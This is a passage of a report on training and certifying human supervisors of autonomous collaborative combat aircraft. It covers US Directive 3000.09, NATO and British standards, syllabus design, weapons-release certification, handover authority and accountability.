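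Even a skilled person would not do this calculation in the middle of a fight. Trevithick reports that Cropsey, the Air Force acquisition general, wants the choice to be largely intuitive for the person in the battle. The crew could do the calculation before take-off and turn it into a few rules. For one sortie, the rules might be to leave unexpected turns alone unless another aircraft is within five miles, and to order the fallback heading if satellite navigation fails.

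The aircraft could also help by predicting how well it will perform and telling the supervisor. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters by steering it or letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". People who received accurate reports failed significantly less often with them than without, but also abandoned more tasks. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed, so the reports may have helped them choose when to rely on it without making them trust it more in general. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes similar results from other experiments with the same method.

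A report made before take-off goes out of date when conditions change. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, had a small ground robot compare its actual position with its predictions. Each check took about 0.003 seconds. If the difference was too large, the robot spent about 46 seconds running new simulations to estimate its chance of finishing on time. A jet at 500 knots would travel more than six nautical miles in that time. Faster computers would shorten the wait, but for now the quick check looks more useful in the air. It could warn a pilot that the jet had left familiar conditions, and the pilot could then switch to the stricter rules from the briefing.

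Software can take some of these decisions away from the supervisor. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests in September 2024 on the X-62, the experimental F-16, with a program that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within set limits. The jet stayed within the limits on all 14 test points, including some on which the pilot tried to break them. If a program like this reliably kept a CCA inside its area and away from other aircraft, leaving a surprising turn alone would be much less dangerous, and supervisors could allow more of them. However, a human flew the jet in these tests, not an agent. Somebody would also have to enter the right limits and change them when a corner of the patrol area closed, and the program could not determine whether a turn within those limits was helping the mission.

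## What the rules require, and how a training programme could be built

For armed aircraft, US policy requires training that helps supervisors understand the autonomy, but it does not specify how much they have to know or how to test them. An air force therefore has to work out most of the syllabus itself, starting from the decisions it will leave to the supervisor.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to armed aircraft, including an armed CCA, but not to unarmed ones such as the Global Hawk and the MQ-25.

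The directive requires the services to certify that operators have had training in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The training must prepare them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

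These duties cover tactical and agent knowledge. The directive does not mention flying skill or a pilot's qualification, and it defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. It also extends the need for agent knowledge to commanders, who may never touch the controls.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no formal definition. American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that judgment does not mean manual control. A person has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The directive also sets no course length, pass mark or interval for reviewing the training.

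Supervisors need to know its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon very well. Such a weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a type of aircraft is not. "Attack those four fighters" is therefore a different kind of order from "attack any fighter of that type in this area", even if both take two taps on a tablet.

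A weapon built to carry out the second order normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it is fielded. At the second review, the officials have to verify that the training works. A CCA that attacks only targets a person has selected would apparently not need this review. Its military service would still have to train and certify the operators, but the three officials would not have to verify that the training works.

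The directive is stricter about retesting software than about retraining people. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the services must test whether later changes have weakened critical safety features. No equivalent rule requires operators to requalify after an update. An update could pass every safety test and still make the aircraft turn for home earlier than its supervisor expects.

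The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered a revision within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed operators' judgement. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision.

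The Pentagon does not always closely follow its existing AI guidance. The GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. If nobody monitors an agent in service, instructors will not find out which new failures they need to teach.

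### Joint, NATO and British standards

The US armed forces used to have joint minimum training standards for drone crews, with four levels of basic qualification that depended mainly on the airspace a crew would use. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cancelled them on 28 August 2025. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cancellation of CJCS Instruction 3255.01* (2025) says only that the standards had served their purpose and names no replacement. Directive 3000.09 still makes the chairman responsible for joint training on autonomous weapons.

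NATO's standards start from aeronautical knowledge. *Guidance for the Training of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators* (ATP-3.3.8.1, 2016) treated some of this knowledge as common to nearly every drone operation, but warned that drones varied so much that a single standard set of skills would be hard to prescribe. The related allied agreement, STANAG 4670, had a firmer title, *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* (2019).

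*Introducing NATO's New UAS Training Methodology* (Haider, 2024) describes a draft revision that NATO expected to approve in 2025. The draft scores each operation on the aircraft's weight, the airspace, whether the operator can see the aircraft, and whether it carries weapons or passengers. The total score and some fixed minimums determine which of three training categories the crew falls into. The highest category is comparable to training for a crewed aircraft and includes instrument flight rules, air traffic control and emergencies.

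A CCA is heavy and armed and flies far out of sight, so its supervisor would probably fall into the highest category. That is defensible, since a jet that strays into an airliner's path is dangerous however good its software. But Haider does not list autonomy as a factor, so a drone flown by hand and one flown by an agent could get the same score. The outline of the three categories does not cover agent knowledge. Anderson lists training among the things NATO members still need to align for autonomous aircraft.

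JSP 936, a 2024 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence, covers artificial intelligence throughout defence. One principle it applies is that the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs. This comes closer to requiring agent knowledge than the NATO draft does, but "appropriately" is as vague as the American phrase. The policy is also written for every kind of AI, so it does not set out what aircrew should be taught.

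The US Air Force's flying manuals for the CCA, which Air Combat Command had drafted by September 2026, may supply the hours, tests and requalification rules that the directive lacks. Search's proposed manual on agents would be used alongside these manuals.

### From decisions to a syllabus

One way to build a syllabus is to list the decisions that a person still has to make. For each decision, the course designers ask what the person has to know, how often normal work will provide practice, and how serious a mistake would be. Military trainers use a similar method called difficulty, importance and frequency analysis.

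Suppose an air force needs supervisors at a ground station to direct two CCAs that protect a tanker. Another crew launches and recovers the CCAs. The software flies them, chooses their positions around the tanker and suggests targets. The supervisor must approve every missile launch.

| Decision | Main knowledge needed | Practice in normal work | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a jet from the launch crew | Aeronautical and agent | Every mission | The jet follows an old order or has too little fuel |
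| Set the patrol area and its limits | Tactical and aeronautical | Every mission | An enemy gets through, or the jet meets other traffic |
| Stop an unexpected turn or allow it | Agent and aeronautical | Occasional | A few lost minutes, or a collision |
| Approve a missile | Tactical and agent | Almost none in peacetime | A friendly aircraft shot down |
| Bring home a damaged jet | Aeronautical and agent | Rare | The jet lost, perhaps over a town |

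Supervisors will keep learning to make the first two decisions on the job. They need to rehearse the last two regularly, because they could serve for years without making either outside training.

An example with invented numbers shows how much experience rehearsal can add. If a supervisor directs 100 missions a year and the agent makes a serious mistake on one mission in 200, the supervisor will see one about every two years. A monthly simulator session with two faults and three surprising but sound decisions would provide 24 faults and 36 such decisions a year. The instructor should explain that faults are more common in the simulator than in flight, or supervisors may become too quick to override the real aircraft.

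### How the mix changes with autonomy

The same method can compare aircraft with different levels of autonomy. The ratings below are inferred from how three aircraft work and how drone crews have performed, and are not an official standard.

| Kind of knowledge | Flown by hand at times (Reaper) | Steered by computer commands (Global Hawk) | Given tasks that an agent carries out (CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
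| Flying skill | High if crews land by hand, low if landing is automatic | Very low | None for the CCA itself |
| Aeronautical knowledge | High | High | High, but a team can share it |
| Tactical knowledge | High | Moderate | High for whoever sets tasks or approves weapons |
| Agent knowledge | Low, mainly the autopilot and lost-link plan | Moderate, mainly what the scripted responses will do | High |

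The tactical ratings reflect the aircraft's missions as well as their autonomy, since the Global Hawk is unarmed. Aeronautical knowledge is the hardest to rate. Better software could plan fuel use or avoid icing, but somebody still has to notice when the software is using the wrong forecast. In the tanker example, the launch crew could check the weather and a second person could watch the fuel. The supervisor could then know less about both, as long as those people were always available.

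### Selecting and teaching the first classes

The early classes could mix fighter pilots, air battle managers and recruits who have never flown. Each candidate would try a short simulator task with two aircraft, including a long stretch in which almost nothing happens. Instructors would keep the scores and later check whether they had predicted performance, a check the Army could not make on its selection test for drone operators.

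Ground school for a recruit would begin with airspace, weather, fuel, aircraft performance and emergencies. Eight weeks is a reasonable first estimate for this part, because the Army once gave its drone operators that long for similar subjects. Tactics and the law of war would follow. To learn about the agent, students would read about its training conditions and known failures and then practise with it, a combination that Bowers and colleagues recommend.

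It is less clear whether recruits need to fly a light aircraft, because the best evidence that they do comes from drones that crews landed by hand. The air force could test this by giving a random half of its recruits about 40 hours in a light aircraft and the other half the same time in a simulator. It would need about 64 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation), so it would have to combine the results of several classes.

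Simulator training would then concentrate on the rare decisions. In one session, jamming could make the display show a jet inside its area when it is outside. In another, the link could fail while the jet has an outdated holding plan. In a third, two radars could report the same false missile. Instructors would not announce which sessions contained a fault.

Live exercises would start with one CCA and add the second once the student could keep track of the first. An instructor with a separate control would step in only to prevent an accident, and would record when and why. These flights would also expose students to problems that simulators tend to leave out, such as a bad radio or a late tanker.

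### Certification to release weapons

The directive requires the services to certify operators but does not specify how. The most important test in this example is whether the supervisor can refuse a bad shot. Some targets would be friendly aircraft with failed transponders, and others would be enemy flights that split up after the supervisor had approved the attack.

A short test would miss many weak candidates. A candidate who makes the wrong choice in one scenario out of 20, on average, has about a 36 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 20 scenarios (0.95²⁰). Over 60 scenarios, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Few schools could run 60 realistic attacks in a single examination, but they could count unannounced scenarios from throughout the course towards the result.

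The scenarios should include real threats too. Otherwise a supervisor could pass by refusing everything, and the tanker would be lost.

### Refreshers and software updates

After certification, squadrons would track how often each supervisor practised the rare decisions, not how many hours they spent on duty. Monthly practice is a cautious starting point, because memory for procedures and formulas can fade within weeks or months. Test results could then show whether supervisors can safely go longer between practice sessions.

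Supervisors could not fully requalify after every software update if updates arrived overnight. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that the Air Force can change the mission autonomy without changing the flight autonomy. Training on engine failures might therefore remain valid after an update that changed only the jet's tactics.

Engineers could run the old and new versions through the same simulated missions and list the cases in which the jets behave differently. An experienced supervisor would then sort the changes into three groups:

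- If the jet only flies more smoothly, supervisors read a note.
- If it patrols differently or turns for home earlier, they practise in the simulator before their next mission.
- If the update changes how the jet identifies targets or when it asks to fire, they take part of the weapons test again.

Squadrons could keep the old version on some aircraft until enough people had qualified on the new one. But nobody should have to direct two jets with different versions at the same time without specific training, because the same order could produce two different manoeuvres.

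### Three starting points

All three kinds of student would take the same weapons test, but they would need different preparation for it.

| Part of the course | Fighter pilot | Air battle manager | New recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground school | Short, mostly about the agent | Fuel, icing, terrain, failures and the agent | Everything, including basic tactics |
| Light aircraft | None | None at first, unless results show a need | A random half of each class |
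| Simulator | Sound decisions that no human pilot would make | Problems that a human pilot would normally solve | Simple patrols first, then all the rare decisions |
| Live exercises | Directing from symbols on a screen | Looking after an aircraft from handover to handover | Longest, with experienced crews nearby |

The pilot already knows air combat, but may mistake an unusual tactic for a fault. A pilot who will direct CCAs from a cockpit also has to pass the tests while flying a simulated fighter, because someone who can direct them well from a quiet desk may not be able to do so while also flying.

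The battle manager has to get used to aircraft with no pilot aboard to question a bad order. An instructor could have the CCA accept an impossible order and see whether the battle manager notices.

The recruit needs the longest course and has nothing to unlearn. Tactical judgement is the biggest gap, because a few months in school cannot replace years of exercises. New graduates could begin with reconnaissance or unarmed patrols and take the weapons test later. This would delay some of the savings from hiring people who are not pilots, but would let the graduates gain experience where mistakes do less harm.

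### Who is in charge at a handover

Even well-trained supervisors can get into trouble if nobody knows who is in charge. Masood argues in *Why air forces must target their CCA doctrine deficit* that air forces will gain no combat advantage from collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) unless they transform their whole operating concept. Handovers are a good place to start, because many people may handle each CCA.

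In the tanker example, the launch crew hands each jet to the ground supervisor, who may later pass it to a fighter pilot. A safe rule would let only one person give the jet tasks at a time. The person handing over the jet would report its task, limits, fuel, weapons status, software version and fallback plan. The person taking over would repeat these and keep or cancel each order still in force. Authority would pass only when the first person confirmed the exchange.

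If the link failed before then, the first person would keep authority. If that person could no longer reach the jet, it would fly to an agreed area and accept commands from the next person listed in the plan. A senior commander who wanted to send it elsewhere would have to ask the person in charge or formally take over control of the jet. This would preserve Penney's rule of a single leader while allowing the diversions that CSIS describes.

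More people could have the authority to stop a jet than to give it tasks. Anyone on the team who saw that a jet was about to collide with something or attack a friendly aircraft could order it to take the fallback heading or hold fire. In other cases they would warn the supervisor, because an unnecessary stop could leave the tanker undefended.

Commanders would also have to set limits before take-off. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or request more instructions from the operator. Anderson notes that NATO's rules of engagement already include some measurable limits, such as safe zones, safe distances and lists of sensitive targets. Supervisors would learn which of these the software checks and which they must check themselves.

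Some limits are harder to write down. Just Security describes drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers the individual tanks, or whether the commander who gave it would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The same problem could arise with a flight of enemy fighters. An approval could expire after a set time, or as soon as the group splits up, so that the supervisor has to look again.

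### Who answers for the outcome

The directive requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses the June 2026 memorandum, which places accountability for AI in the military chain of command. This placement rules out blaming the software alone, but does not settle how to divide responsibility between several people.

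It would be sensible to hold each person responsible for the decisions he or she made. The commander would answer for sending the jets and for the limits set on them, and the supervisor for the targets he or she approved. If the supervisor had never learned about an update that changed how the jet identified targets, the officers who declared that supervisor qualified would answer for that. Investigators would need a record of who was in charge, which software was running and what each person could see. This is a proposal for doctrine, and a court could divide the blame differently.

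The supervisor's role may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. If CCAs worked this way, a distracted supervisor would let an attack go ahead, whereas under the present rule someone must actively decide to attack. The weapons test would then have to include long, quiet periods.

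### Savings and future commanders

In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article, Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers argue that air forces will not soon be able to save money by copying software instead of training people, as some supporters of autonomy hope. Sensors can show friendly aircraft as enemies, or aircraft where there are none. Experienced pilots can recognise that they do not understand the situation, look for more information and reduce the risk. The officers doubt that software can do the same.

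They wrote before the CCAs had flown with mission autonomy, and the jets have since practised air combat beyond visual range. Those flights are a limited test of their argument, because a real enemy would try to deceive the sensors. If they are partly right, the supervisor has to supply the judgement the aircraft lack, and cutting the supervisor's training would leave the team without it.

Frequent updates would use up part of the savings too. If 40 supervisors each spent half a day on an update every week for 50 weeks, the squadron would lose 1,000 working days a year, or between four and five full-time jobs. Training the supervisors might still cost less than training 40 fighter pilots, but a budget that covered only the first course would be too low.

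The effect on future commanders would take longer to appear. Fighter pilots learn as wingmen before they lead, so if CCAs replace many wingmen, fewer people will gain the experience that Browne and colleagues value. The shortage may not show until that generation is due to command. The Navy plans to give command of its MQ-25 squadrons to aviators from other aircraft, which works only while it has enough of those aviators. But officers who trained on drones from the start already command Air Force squadrons, so people can become commanders without first flying crewed aircraft.

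An air force could protect this experience by having supervisors fly as wingmen in simulators, serve aboard radar aircraft and plan large exercises. This would make the career more expensive, but supervisors would practise tactical decisions that the software normally makes for them.

The services may have to settle these careers soon. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army is expanding its robotics careers and that a Senate bill would create a robotics command with its own career fields. A new field could accept pilots, battle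 managers and recruits at first, and set permanent entry requirements after the early classes have produced results.
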